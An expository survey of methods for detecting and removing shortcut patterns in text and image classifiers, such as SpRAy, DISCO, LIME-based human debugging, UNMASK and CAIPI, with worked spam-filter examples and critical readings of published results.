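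On the horse pictures in PASCAL VOC, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs, the analysis produced four groups for an older type of image classifier. One contained horses with riders, and another contained hurdles and other riding equipment. The other two contained upright and wide pictures, respectively, with a photographer's source tag in the corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and nobody seems to have noticed it before. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a car changed the prediction from car to horse. A person has to interpret the groups because the analysis can split one shortcut into two groups, as it did with the tag.

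SpRAy showed that a neural network trained on the same pictures based its aeroplane predictions partly on the padding added to make images square. Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed this when they inspected heatmaps by eye. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) adapts the method to larger datasets. It uses the eigenvectors from the clustering step to plot each heatmap as a point in two dimensions, so that a person can look for unusual clumps.

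Colour and background texture are harder to find because they occupy the same pixels as the object. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* recommends clustering attributions from a deeper layer of the network, where such properties are often easier to separate. In its example, half of the handwritten zeros were red and all other digits were white. The analysis cleanly separated the zeros the model recognised by colour from those it recognised by shape. The method performed poorly in experiments with complex features and very small minority groups.

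### Patterns the model uses and patterns that only correlate

A developer cannot tell from the labelled data alone which of the available patterns a classifier adopted, as the stars and moons example showed. Because computing attributions takes effort, a developer might prefer to use a pattern miner such as GrASP, which searches the labelled data for phrases typical of one class. But it would return the same phrases whatever model had been trained on those data.

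Searching the model's predictions is better than searching the labels, but it is not enough, as the spam filter from case A shows. A common measure of association between a pattern and a class is normalised pointwise mutual information, which is log(P(class | pattern)/P(class)) divided by −log P(class and pattern). It is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if they always occur together.

| Pattern | Association with the label "spam" | Association with the prediction "spam" | Does the filter use it? |
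|---|---|---|---|
| Footer | 0.86 | 1.00 | yes |
| Password request | 0.62 | 0.54 | no |

The filter doesn't use the request, but the request has an association of 0.54 with the filter's predictions because messages with a request usually have the footer too. Finding out which of the two the filter uses requires either examining the model's internals, for example with gradients, or changing the input and observing the output.

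*DISCO* (Zhang, Setty and colleagues, 2024) takes the second approach. It collects frequent phrases from the training texts and keeps those strongly associated with one prediction. It then inserts each phrase into texts on which the model is nearly undecided, and keeps the phrase only if the average prediction for that class exceeds 0.7. In one collection of short film reviews, 125 phrases were frequent enough, 67 of them correlated with a prediction, and only 17 passed the final test. In a collection of longer reviews, 154 of 228 passed. One phrase that passed, "because he's", made a BERT model predict a negative review although it expresses no opinion.

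Zhang and colleagues also planted meaningless phrases in the training data and checked whether the method found them. When the phrases were common and strongly tied to one label, it found all of them on three of four datasets. But the method inserts phrases into text, which often makes the text ungrammatical, so the objection about unfamiliar inputs applies here too. The method also keeps every phrase that affects the model's predictions, including "the best movie" as a sign of a positive review, so a person must decide which ones are legitimate.

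### Stability across training runs

Each of these methods describes a single trained model. Retraining produces a new model, which may rely on different patterns even if it is trained on the same data and only the seed changes. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, measured how much the seed alone changes explanations. They fine-tuned 200 copies of a language model on each of several datasets, selected models with statistically indistinguishable accuracy and texts on which all the models agreed, and computed LRP scores for every word. Their stability measure correlates each model's scores for a text with the average scores of the other models, then averages those correlations. The measure is 1 for identical explanations and about 0 for random ones.

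The simplest task was to tell sentences containing "John" from the same sentences with "James". The explanations were almost perfectly stable, and nearly all the relevance fell on the name. Shuffling the words reduced stability slightly. Loncour and colleagues then replaced "James" with a random word, so that only the absence of "John" marked the second class. Stability in that class dropped to around 0.7. LRP can only score words that are present, so it could not assign relevance to the missing "John". Relevance instead tended to fall on words at the beginning and end of the sentence or near the replaced word. A spam filter that flags messages for lacking a signature would pose the same problem.

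Explanation stability differed most between real tasks. Explanations were more stable for separating astrophysics abstracts from mathematics abstracts, which differ in vocabulary, than for separating French news reports from opinion pieces. The texts also differed in length and language, so the comparison does not isolate the cause. But it suggests that a list of patterns from a single run is least reliable on subtle tasks, where a few words are not enough to identify the class.

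Since a fair comparison already requires several baseline models trained with different seeds, the developer can compute attributions for all of them and count how often each pattern ranks near the top. If a footer ranks high in every one of 20 runs, the models' reliance on it comes from the data and the training procedure, and removing it should affect nearly every retrained model. A phrase that ranks high in only four runs may be a real shortcut in those models, or the attribution method may have ranked it high by chance. Removing it will probably change the average result very little.

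## Deciding which patterns should go

An explanation method ranks patterns by how strongly they influence the predictions, and in a good classifier the core patterns should come near the top. In case B of the spam filter, the most influential pattern was the password request, and removing it ruined the filter. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021) describes the same difficulty with a classifier for hateful and offensive tweets. The researchers listed the words with the highest attributions on misclassified tweets, excluding every word in a lexicon of hate speech because those words do indicate toxicity. They judged the remaining items, which were "you", "the", "@" and some punctuation, to be shortcuts. They needed the lexicon because the attributions alone did not separate shortcuts from words that indicate toxicity.

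The developer can't decide which patterns to remove from training-data statistics alone either, because the footer and the password request both predict spam in that data. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) point out in *Competency Problems* that researchers who report spurious correlations usually don't say how to tell them from legitimate ones. The developer needs information about the task itself, which can come from people who know the task or from an experiment that edits inputs in ways that should leave the correct answer unchanged.

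### Asking people: the LIME experiments of 2016

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether people with no training in machine learning can decide which words to remove. They used the posts about Christianity and atheism described earlier, from the standard 20 Newsgroups collection. Even without the headers, the classifier picked up another shortcut in these posts, the names of people who posted often.

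To test on data unlike the training posts, Ribeiro and colleagues collected 819 web pages about each of the two subjects, where headers and posters' names wouldn't help. They trained two support vector machines, a type of classifier that looks for the widest possible gap between two classes. They trained one on the original posts and the other on a version from which they had manually removed many of the features that don't generalise.

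| Training data | Accuracy on held-out newsgroup posts | Accuracy on the web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original posts | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Manually cleaned posts | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Guessing would score 50% on the web pages, so the first classifier had learned very little about religion. Cleaning the data lowered the newsgroup score by 5.4 points and raised the web page score by 11.7, as in case A. With 1,638 pages, the standard error of each web score is only about 1.2 points, so the gain is not due to chance in which pages the researchers collected.

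In the first experiment, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, judged which of the two classifiers would do better in the real world. They saw both classifiers' explanations side by side for six posts, with six highlighted words each. A hundred workers took part in each of four conditions, which combined two explanation methods with two ways of choosing the posts. Workers did well in all four conditions, whereas choosing by newsgroup accuracy would have led to the wrong classifier. They did best with LIME explanations of posts selected by SP-LIME.

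The second experiment, the three rounds of word deletion mentioned earlier, started from the worse classifier. Ten workers each looked at ten posts, with ten highlighted words per post, and marked the words that the classifier should not use. Ribeiro and colleagues removed each worker's words and retrained, which gave ten classifiers. Five new workers then did the same for each classifier, which gave 50 classifiers, and a third round gave 250. The workers judged the words only by their meaning. They had no access to the web pages and did not know about the test on them.

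A round took 3.6 minutes on average, so each final classifier needed just under 11 minutes of human work. With SP-LIME, the three rounds removed an average of 200 words. At least half of the workers had chosen 174 of these words, and all of them had chosen 68. Ribeiro and colleagues plotted the accuracies without listing them. Their graph shows that average accuracy on the web pages improved and that the classifiers' accuracies differed less in later rounds. *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021), a survey of 15 such studies, also describes an improvement after every round.

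The agreement between workers shows only that they shared an idea of what was relevant. Better evidence that they were right is that the classifier improved on web pages the workers had never seen. Ribeiro and colleagues report no control in which words were removed at random, so part of the gain could have come from deleting words of any kind. That part is probably small, because so many of the shortcuts were header fields and names.

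A bigger worry is that the task was easy to judge, since nobody needs special knowledge to see that "Host" has nothing to do with religion. According to Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 5 of the 15 studies used 20 Newsgroups because it has many obvious artifacts, and only two tested pre-trained language models such as BERT. They rule out this kind of correction for some tasks, such as spotting deceptive reviews, because lay people are bad at the task itself. For medical records, they suggest that doctors give the feedback. In one study they cite, human feedback worked better against gender bias in an abusive-language detector than against the less obvious differences between reviews of different product types.

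Explanations can also help people notice a shortcut in photographs. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 pictures in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Before seeing explanations, 12 students mentioned snow as a possible cue and 10 trusted the classifier. Afterwards, 25 mentioned snow and 3 trusted the classifier. The study had no comparison group that looked at the same pictures twice without explanations, but the change is large.

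People agree less when the words are socially loaded. In *Features or Spurious Artifacts?*, Ramponi and Tonelli (2022) took the 200 words and word fragments that best predicted hate speech across four online platforms and had two annotators decide whether each was potentially hateful and whether it referred to a minority. Both annotators had a background in linguistics and had worked on hate speech with non-governmental organisations, and they saw each item in five real posts. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.69 at first and 0.83 after they discussed their differences. Some of the remaining cases were ambiguous fragments, and others were real disagreements about what a term means.

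A developer cannot avoid such judgements by keeping whatever predicts the label in every dataset, because several sources of data can share a shortcut, as the question-answering datasets described earlier did. Ramponi and Tonelli found that averaging scores over the platforms lowered the rank of some platform-specific items. Although "RT", which marks a reposted message, ranked third on Twitter, it fell out of the top ten in the average. But the annotators classed eight of the ten items with the highest average scores as spurious, including "people", "women" and two plural endings.

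### Editing the input and keeping the answer

An experiment can check people's opinions about which patterns are relevant. Like the contrastive evaluation described earlier, it runs the filter on each message with and without the footer, but it also requires that the correct label stay the same. A spam message is still spam without its footer, so a filter that stops flagging it was relying on a shortcut. Removing the password request, however, may make the message harmless, in which case the filter would be correct to stop flagging it.

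| After the pattern is gone | The correct label is the same | The correct label is different |
|---|---|---|
| The prediction changes | The model relied on a shortcut | The model responded properly to a core pattern |
| The prediction stays the same | The model did not depend on the pattern here | The model neglected a core pattern |

Occlusion includes no check on the correct label, so it can tell the two rows of the table apart but not the two columns.

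In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) automate the search for shortcuts, using this kind of edit as the central step. Their main task is natural language inference. A classifier reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). They trained BERT and the related model RoBERTa on MNLI, a large collection of such pairs.

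First, the language model GPT-4o reads 5,000 training pairs in small batches, without their labels. It is told to propose surface patterns that recur but that the task does not require, and to write each one as a line of Python code that checks whether a pair has the pattern. One such line checks whether the two sentences share more than two words. Another checks whether the hypothesis contains "no", "not", "never" or another word from a fixed list. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, looks for mistakes in the code, and GPT-4o rewrites the faulty lines. On MNLI, GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns, and 172 were left after the repairs and the removal of near-duplicates. At this stage, a language model decides what the task requires instead of a crowd worker.

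Ravuru and Srivastava then run the code on all the examples, split them into two parts, and filter the patterns statistically. A pattern must be associated with a label in the first part, after a correction for the number of comparisons, and again in the second. They measure the association's strength with the odds ratio. For example, 53% of pairs are contradictions when the hypothesis contains a negation word, compared with about 28% when it does not. The odds are 0.53/0.47 and 0.28/0.72, so the odds ratio is about 2.9. They keep the ten patterns with the best combined scores for strength, frequency and precision.

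Before the edits, an easier screen uses existing examples in which the pattern points to the wrong label. If the model predicts that wrong label more often on these examples than on examples without the pattern, the pattern stays on the list. All ten patterns passed this screen for both models.

GPT-4o then rewrites examples to remove the pattern. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the new pair without knowing the original label. If the labels differ, GPT-4o gets feedback and tries again. For each accepted edit, Ravuru and Srivastava compute

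Δp = p(y | edited pair) − p(y | original pair),

where y is the label that the pattern predicts and p is the classifier's probability for it. They count a pattern as confirmed if the average probability falls by more than 3 percentage points and the fall is significant at the 1% level. A human reviewer who checked 100 accepted edits, half of them from a second task, found that 94 had kept the correct label and 98 had removed the pattern.

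### Which patterns the models used

The edits confirmed 9 of the 10 patterns on BERT and 6 on RoBERTa, and the results were the same for all three training seeds. Five of the ten patterns are listed here.

| Pattern | Label it predicts | Odds ratio | Average Δp on BERT, in points | Edited pairs | Confirmed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | 106 | both |
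| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | 93 | both |
| Negation word in hypothesis | contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | 421 | both |
| "There", "is", "are" or "was" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 | 78 | BERT only |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | 27 | neither |

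The pattern in the last row has the strongest association with its label, but it failed on both models. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that a high odds ratio in the data does not guarantee that a model uses the pattern. They are right in general, as the password request in case A shows, but this example is weak evidence. The average shift is almost as large as the one for negation words, and the pattern failed mainly because there were only 27 edited pairs. They estimate that a test with so few pairs would detect an effect of this size only about a third of the time. The fourth row is stronger evidence. With 78 pairs, the shift on RoBERTa was indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.91), so the two models seem to have learned different things from the same data.

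An edit can also change more than its target. In one published example, about temples in Nepal, the original hypothesis was that "neither Hindu nor Buddhist temples may take the pagoda form" because no one knew the style. In the edited version, the temples "cannot use the pagoda form because this construction style is unknown". The edit removed four of the ten patterns at once, because GPT-4o by default targets all the confirmed patterns it finds in an example. It also changed the premise and the hypothesis's grammar. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that Δp measures the effect of the whole edit, and treat it as an upper limit on what any one pattern contributes.

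Another problem with this example is that the edited hypothesis is still negative. It passes the check because the fixed list contains "can't" but not "cannot". The edit therefore tests whether the model depends on particular negation words, and the developer learns little from it about how the model handles negation in general.

### What correcting the confirmed patterns achieved

Ravuru and Srivastava use the lines of code to sort training examples into groups by label and by whether each confirmed pattern is present. They then reweight the data or retrain parts of the model. One of their methods, deep feature reweighting, retrains only the last layer on equal numbers of examples from every group. Another, a product of experts, pairs the classifier during training with a simple model that sees only the patterns, so that learning the same patterns does less to reduce the classifier's training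 loss. Because Ravuru and Srivastava do not delete words from the training data, their results are relevant to choosing patterns but are not evidence that deleting them works.

The shifted test was HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed so that classifiers relying on word overlap do poorly, like the doctor and lawyer pairs described earlier. When Ravuru and Srivastava combined the product of experts with weights for the groups, BERT's accuracy on HANS rose from 52.41% to 64.99%, a gain of 12.58 points. The standard deviation over three seeds was 1.65 points before and 4.44 after, so the standard error of the gain is about 2.7 points. Accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs fell by no more than 1.2 points. RoBERTa started at 74.48% on HANS and gained 4.08 points.

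The overall score obscures BERT's remaining errors because it includes the entailing pairs, which BERT nearly always got right both before and after. On the simplest pairs that are not entailments, its accuracy rose from 9.5% to 55.5%, with a standard deviation of 18.5 points between seeds. On the two harder kinds, accuracy rose from 1.4% to 19.3% and from 5.3% to 34.7%, so BERT still got most of those pairs wrong.

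A simpler list of patterns produced much of the same gain. With the plain product of experts, the UNMASK patterns gave 63.84% on HANS, while the ten single words most closely associated with the labels gave 60.49%. The simpler list, which required neither a language model nor any edits, therefore achieved about 8 of the 11 points gained over the original model. Ravuru and Srivastava tested it with only one seed, so the size of the difference between the two lists is uncertain.

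The second task was CivilComments, a collection of online comments that a classifier must label as toxic or not. Its 16 groups combine the two labels with eight identities that comments mention, such as Muslim or female. Retraining BERT's last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 58.97% to 71.84%, while average accuracy fell from 92.59% to 90.99%. An earlier study reached 70.1% worst-group accuracy with the same method and hand-labelled groups. A list of single words that passed the same statistical filter gave 68.19%.

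These figures don't show how much the edits themselves contributed. Ravuru and Srivastava isolate this in one comparison. On BERT, one of the ten CivilComments patterns, the use of interjections, failed a stricter test in which GPT-4o removed only that pattern. Dropping it from the groups raised worst-group accuracy by 1.17 points, but the standard error of that difference is about 2 points, given the reported spread over three seeds.

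They also tried the procedure on a task where it should find nothing, telling positive film reviews from negative ones in two standard datasets, SST-2 and IMDB. The statistical filter selected ten patterns for each dataset, all of them lists of opinion words such as "excellent" or "terrible". Five of the SST-2 patterns and eight of the IMDB patterns occurred often enough for the edit test, which confirmed none of them. The average shifts were 0.26 points for SST-2 and 0.67 for IMDB.

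Ravuru and Srivastava then corrected the IMDB model for those eight patterns anyway, as a developer relying on the statistical filter alone would have done. Retraining the last layer left accuracy on IMDB almost unchanged (92.07% before, 91.85% after). On three other collections of opinions, accuracy rose by 1.2 points on one and fell by 0.8 and 3.7 points on the other two. The test used one model and one seed, so the small differences mean little, but there is no sign that the correction helped.

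Ravuru and Srivastava explain the sentiment result by saying that opinion words are what the task measures, and that the models have learned to ignore these words as surface cues. It seems more likely that the edited reviews still contained equivalent signs of sentiment. To keep a review positive without "excellent", GPT-4o has to leave or add some other sign of approval, which the classifier also recognises. If so, the test showed that the model did not depend on those particular words, which is still a good reason to leave them in the data.

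### Patterns that are partly core and partly shortcut

The edit test gave a very different result for insults. In CivilComments, removing words such as "idiot" and "stupid" lowered the probability that BERT assigned to "toxic" by 66.8 points, the largest shift of the ten patterns, and Ravuru and Srivastava list these words among the spurious features. Ramponi and Tonelli's annotators put "stupid" and "idiots" among the authentic signs of hate speech. Both classifications make sense. A comment can remain toxic without its insults, so its correct label often stays the same after the edit. But an insult is still evidence of toxicity, and nobody would want a classifier to ignore it.

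Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, offer a vocabulary for such cases. They define two probabilities for a feature xᵢ and a label y, where Y(·) is the label the example would have if someone set the feature as shown:

- Probability of necessity: PN = P(Y(Xᵢ ≠ xᵢ) ≠ y | Xᵢ = xᵢ, Y = y). This is the chance that an example with the feature and the label would lose the label if the feature were different.
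- Probability of sufficiency: PS = P(Y(Xᵢ = xᵢ) = y | Xᵢ ≠ xᵢ, Y ≠ y). This is the chance that an example with neither would gain the label if it had the feature.

A word's necessity and sufficiency both depend on the rest of the text, so Joshi and colleagues average them over contexts. A director's name in a film review scores low on both, because changing the name would leave the opinion unchanged. For negation, the two can differ. Suppose the premise is that a price difference adds up to a large sum over time, and the hypothesis is "The differential will not grow". Removing "not" removes the contradiction, so the word is necessary. But it is far from sufficient, because many sentences contain "not" without contradicting anything.

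Word overlap also belongs in this second group. "The actor paid the doctor" follows from "The doctor was paid by the actor", but replacing "actor" with "teacher" in the first sentence breaks the entailment. Most random changes to the shared words will also break it, although a synonym would not.

For a pattern like this, a simple edit test gives the wrong result. If the developer deletes "not" and the prediction flips, the model may be doing what it should. GPT-4o could produce valid edits for negation in UNMASK only because it searched for rewordings that kept the meaning, as in the Nepal example. The developer can instead keep the pattern and change the rest of the input until the correct label is different, which shows whether the pattern alone is enough to produce the prediction. Joshi and colleagues warn that the new material may be difficult for other reasons. They tested a large version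 of RoBERTa on pairs with high word overlap and no entailment, and it scored 56.2% on those from HANS and 93.6% on those from MNLI itself. The HANS pairs use constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as the passive voice, so some of the errors on HANS probably come from unfamiliar grammar and not from reliance on overlap. The same caution applies to the HANS gain from UNMASK.

Removing a necessary pattern harms the classifier. Joshi and colleagues gradually erased information about word overlap from a network's internal representation, and did the same for an irrelevant pattern they had planted, a pair of exclamation marks at the end of the hypothesis. Erasing the exclamation marks made little difference to accuracy, but erasing overlap sharply reduced it on the pairs they measured, the minority for which overlap points to the wrong label.

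Breaking the link between overlap and the label is safer, but it doesn't make the model equally good with and without the pattern. Joshi and colleagues trained one model only on high-overlap pairs, with all labels equally common, so that overlap could not predict the label. The model still did badly on low-overlap pairs, especially entailments. This may be because different pairs require different knowledge. Recognising that "the whole week" means "the entire week" takes vocabulary, while recognising that someone who lives in northern Canada stays in a cold place takes knowledge of Canada. With the exclamation marks, the model did about equally well on both groups. So after a correction for a mixed pattern, low worst-group accuracy doesn't prove that the model still uses the shortcut.

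Gardner and colleagues would avoid the classification. They argue that in complex language tasks every correlation between a single simple feature and the label is spurious. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) questions whether all these correlations have the same status, and describes an older view that a correlation is spurious only if it has no direct causal explanation. But it also observes that the frequency of negation can vary between datasets, so a classifier that depends on negation being rare has not mastered the task. Even if Gardner and colleagues are right that the correlation between a word and the label is spurious, the word may still be needed to understand the sentence, so their argument gives no reason to delete it.

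Terms for social groups illustrate the drawbacks of deletion. Classifiers often learn to treat words such as "Muslim" or "gay" as signs of hate speech because hateful posts often mention these groups. In *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020) trained BERT on posts from Gab, a social network with a high rate of hate speech. The model flagged about 22% of 12,500 *New York Times* articles that mentioned such groups and that the researchers assumed contained no hate speech.

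Deleting 25 group terms from all the training and test texts reduced the share of articles flagged to about 10%. But the F1 score for detecting hate speech on Gab fell from 67.9 to 63.4, averaged over ten runs, and the share of hateful posts the model caught fell from 67% to 60%. Much hate speech is recognisable only if one can see whom it is about. The original model trained on posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, flagged only about 8% of the articles, and deleting the terms that mattered in that dataset barely changed the figure.

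Ramponi and Tonelli report a similar tradeoff. Correcting their classifiers with the spurious identity terms substantially improved fairness on other platforms but reduced robustness. Reweighting can lead to the same tradeoff. When Ravuru and Srivastava applied a product of experts to CivilComments, using their patterns instead of simpler word lists made the classifier more accurate on harmless comments about each of the eight identities, but less accurate on toxic comments about each of them.

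Training a classifier to rely more on words that look like core patterns can increase false alarms. *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias* (2022) examines sexism and hate speech detectors trained on texts whose core features had been edited. These detectors wrongly flagged harmless uses of identity and gender terms more often than detectors trained on the original data. Adding a more varied set of edits reduced these errors.

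A developer who finds a mixed pattern therefore has good reason to keep it in the text and change how the model uses it. Kennedy and colleagues did this by adding an explanation penalty on the 25 group terms. With a weak penalty, the model had an F1 score of 69.5 on Gab and flagged about 17% of the news articles. With a penalty ten times as strong, the F1 score was 66.7 and the model flagged 10% of the articles. It raised about as few false alarms as it did after deletion, and it detected hate speech better than it did then.

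## Changing the training data

After choosing a pattern to remove, the developer must change the training data so that the pattern no longer predicts the label. Some methods also discard a lot of useful text, and others leave a new clue in the pattern's place. The table shows how each method changes one spam message in case A, where the shortcut is the footer, which appears in 95% of spam and 5% of legitimate mail.

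| Change | What the training data then contain | Same change to new messages? |
|---|---|---|
| None | "Confirm your password today. Sent with FreeMail." (spam) | |
| Delete the footer everywhere | "Confirm your password today." (spam) | yes |
| Mask it with a constant | "Confirm your password today. XXXX" (spam), with XXXX at the end of every other message too | yes |
| Replace it with a random ending | "Confirm your password today. Sent from my phone." (spam) | no |
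| Drop every message that has it | nothing from this message | yes, delete the footer |
| Add a counterexample with the same label | the original, and "Confirm your password today." (spam) | no |
| Add a counterexample with the same footer | the original, and "Confirm your booking today. Sent with FreeMail." (legitimate) | no |
| Spread the footer over both classes | the original, and "Lunch is at noon. Sent with FreeMail." (legitimate), where the developer added the footer | no |
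| Reweight | the original, counted 0.53 times | no |

### Deleting, masking and replacing

Deletion removes only the pattern, which is harmless when the pattern is a fixed block of text such as a footer. Deleting words from the middle of sentences does more harm. In the hate speech experiment, it left the detector unable to identify whom a post was about. Deletion can also leave traces. If the mail service prints a line of dashes above its footer and the developer deletes only the words, the dashes still predict spam as well as the footer did, like the header tag in case C.

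Text deleted from the training messages also needs to be deleted from new messages. A filter that only counts words from its training data will ignore an unfamiliar footer, but the footer will affect a neural network's output in a way that training has not shaped.

Masking keeps the layout of the input intact, which matters for images and tables, where the model requires a value in every position. The common mistake is to put the mask only where the pattern was. If "XXXX" replaces the footer and appears nowhere else, it occurs in 95% of spam and 5% of legitimate mail, and the filter can use it just as it used the footer. To carry no information, the mask must appear in every message. Methods that automatically hide the strongest features of each input carry the same risk, because the mask's position depends on the input.

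A replacement value looks more natural than a mask. Michiels, De Vos and Suykens (2023), in *Increasing Performance And Sample Efficiency With Model-agnostic Interactive Feature Attributions*, use the feature's average, or its median if it takes only discrete values. But if a developer overwrites only the suspicious blood pressures in a table with the average, an unusual number of patients will have exactly that value, and the model can learn to recognize them. Shuffling the whole column among all patients avoids this. The model also trains on the feature's usual range of values and can learn to ignore them, so new inputs don't need to be changed. The drawback is that shuffling creates some impossible combinations, such as a newborn with an elderly person's blood pressure.

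The random draw has to ignore the label. *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (Teso and Kersting, 2018) lists several ways to replace an irrelevant feature, including copying its value from another training example of the same class. In case A, copying within the class would put a footer back into 95% of the spam.

### Dropping every example that contains the pattern

*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* calls dropping the affected examples the most naive approach and warns that they also contain useful features. In case A, dropping the messages with a footer removes half of the 10,000 messages and changes the share of spam, since the remaining 5,000 include 4,750 legitimate messages and only 250 spam. With spam this rare, even a message that asks for a password is spam only 23% of the time, so the most accurate filter for these data labels everything legitimate. Balancing the classes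 again by discarding legitimate mail leaves 500 messages.

If most examples contain the pattern, the developer can instead drop the examples without it. Either way, the pattern no longer varies in the training data, so the model can't learn to use it. But the model also isn't trained on the kind of input that was removed.

Lertvittayakumjorn, Choshen and colleagues (2021) tested this kind of filtering on the newsgroup posts about religion, using GrASP, the pattern miner mentioned earlier. GrASP first tags every word with properties such as its part of speech, sentiment and broader category. It then selects the properties that are most informative about the label and combines them into patterns, which may have gaps between words. One pattern, "a type of sacrament", covers "liturgy", "baptism", "confession" and "Eucharist", so a person can judge all these words at once.

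The task was to separate posts about Christianity from posts about atheism and from a miscellaneous religion group. GrASP found 133 patterns that pointed to one class with at least 75% precision. The researchers read them and judged 40 irrelevant, including names such as "Keith" and "Mozumder", generic words such as "cheers" and "recent", and the sign ">" followed by "#". They dropped every training post that matched any of the 40 and trained a small neural network on the rest. As a control, they trained the same network on a random sample of the original posts with the same number of examples in each class. The shifted test used the web pages about religion that Ribeiro and colleagues had collected.

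| Test data | Measure | Random sample of equal size | Filtered posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | accuracy | 0.810 ± 0.03 | 0.800 ± 0.01 |
| Newsgroup posts | macro-F1 | 0.818 ± 0.03 | 0.804 ± 0.01 |
| Religion web pages | accuracy | 0.674 ± 0.03 | 0.725 ± 0.06 |
| Religion web pages | macro-F1 | 0.682 ± 0.03 | 0.739 ± 0.05 |

(Averages and standard deviations over five runs.)

On the web pages, accuracy rose by 5.1 points, with a standard error of about 3 points and a 95% confidence interval from roughly −2 to +12. The gain in macro-F1 is slightly clearer, at 5.7 points with a standard error of 2.6, but its interval also includes zero. On the newsgroup posts, accuracy fell by 1 point, which is less than the standard error of 1.4 points. These results suggest that filtering helped on the web pages, but five runs are too few to establish it. If the averages and spreads stayed the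 same, 20 runs per arm would be enough.

The control rules out dataset size and class balance as explanations for the gain, but post length may also have affected the result. A long post is more likely than a short one to match at least one of the 40 patterns, so the posts left after filtering were probably shorter than those in the random sample.

The patterns in this experiment came from the labelled data, not from a model, and nobody checked whether the network relied on "cheers" or "Keith" before removing the posts that contained them. The experiment is therefore evidence about changing the data, but not about using explanations to decide what to change. If the network had ignored most of the 40 patterns, removing the posts that matched them would have lost useful text with no benefit.

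### Adding counterexamples

Adding counterexamples keeps all the original data, but it works only if some counterexamples remove the pattern and others add it. Suppose the developer in case A copies every message that has the footer, deletes the footer from the copy, and adds the copy with its original label. Among the messages with a footer, 95% are still spam, because the copies have no footer. The best filter for these data flags every message with a footer and uses the password request for the rest. In deployment, it correctly classifies 50% of messages with the footer and 85% of those without, or 67.5% overall. If the developer also adds the footer to copies of the messages that lack it, the footer becomes equally common in both classes, and the filter's accuracy rises to 85%.

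Teso and Kersting's method CAIPI creates counterexamples from a person's corrections to explanations. The name comes from the caipirinha, a cocktail made with limes, because the method uses LIME. It works as follows:

1. Train the classifier on a small set of labelled examples.
2. Choose an unlabelled example from which the classifier should learn a lot, such as one close to its decision boundary.
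3. Show a person the example, the predicted label and a LIME explanation of the prediction.
4. If both the prediction and the explanation are right, the person does nothing. If the prediction is wrong, the person gives the correct label. If the prediction is right but the explanation includes irrelevant features, the person marks those features.
5. For each marked feature, make *c* copies of the example in which that feature has a different value and the label is the same.
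6. Add the example and its copies to the training data, retrain the classifier, and return to step 2. Stop when the classifier is good enough or the allowed number of rounds is over.

A correction that marks |C| features creates *c* × |C| counterexamples, where the developer chooses *c* to suit the application. If the person marks "Sent" and "FreeMail" and *c* is 3, the training data gain six copies of the message.

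This works for a linear support vector machine because counterexamples can force the weight on an irrelevant feature to zero. Suppose the classifier's score is w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + b, where φ₂ is the irrelevant feature. Two counterexamples made from the same input share φ₁ but have different values, a and a′, for φ₂. If both lie on the same edge of the gap between the classes, their scores are equal, so w₂(a − a′) = 0 and w₂ must be zero. Counterexamples far from the boundary don't impose this constraint, so many of them may have no effect. Teso and Kersting suggest adding only counterexamples that influence the current model, but leave this for future work.

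### What CAIPI achieved in 2018

The largest effect in the original experiments came from a set of 70,000 small pictures of clothing in ten classes. Each picture had a 4 × 4 patch in a random corner. The patch's shade of grey depended on the class in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. A simple neural network classified 48% of the test pictures correctly. Adding one counterexample with a randomised patch for each training picture raised this to 82%. With more counterexamples per picture, accuracy passed the 85% the network reached with Ross and colleagues' explanation penalty.

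A program marked every patch correctly in this experiment, with no person involved, so the 34-point gain shows what perfect corrections can do. The network given one counterexample per picture also had twice as many training pictures as the uncorrected network. No control network was trained on extra unmodified copies to match that number, but this probably matters little, since such copies would have kept the patch just as predictive.

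In a second experiment, Teso and Kersting used Ross and colleagues' coloured images and simulated corrections favouring first the corner rule and then the top-row rule. The corrections steered a support vector machine designed to use few features, but had little effect on one designed to spread its weight over many. The second machine could still fit all the data by combining both rules, so whether counterexamples work depends on the learner as well as the data.

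Their third experiment used the posts about atheism and Christianity, with a simulated user who treated about a fifth of the words as relevant. The corrections steadily brought the LIME explanations closer to those words. This is a weaker result than an improvement on new data would be, because the corrections trained the model on which words were relevant.

Real people took part only in a separate questionnaire about trust. Seventeen students watched a classifier learn a simple rule about 3 × 3 images. The predictions were the same each time, but the explanations varied. Without explanations, 6 students believed that the classifier had learned the correct rule, compared with 11 when the explanations converged on it and 2 when the explanations did not.

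### When the marked feature does matter

A counterexample with an unchanged label implies that the changed feature has no effect. Michiels and colleagues work this out for a linear model. If feature *k* has weight wₖ, changing its value from xₖ to bₖ changes the output by wₖ(xₖ − bₖ). Giving the counterexample the original label pushes this difference, and therefore the weight, towards zero. This is right for a footer, but features such as negation or the size of a house should have some influence.

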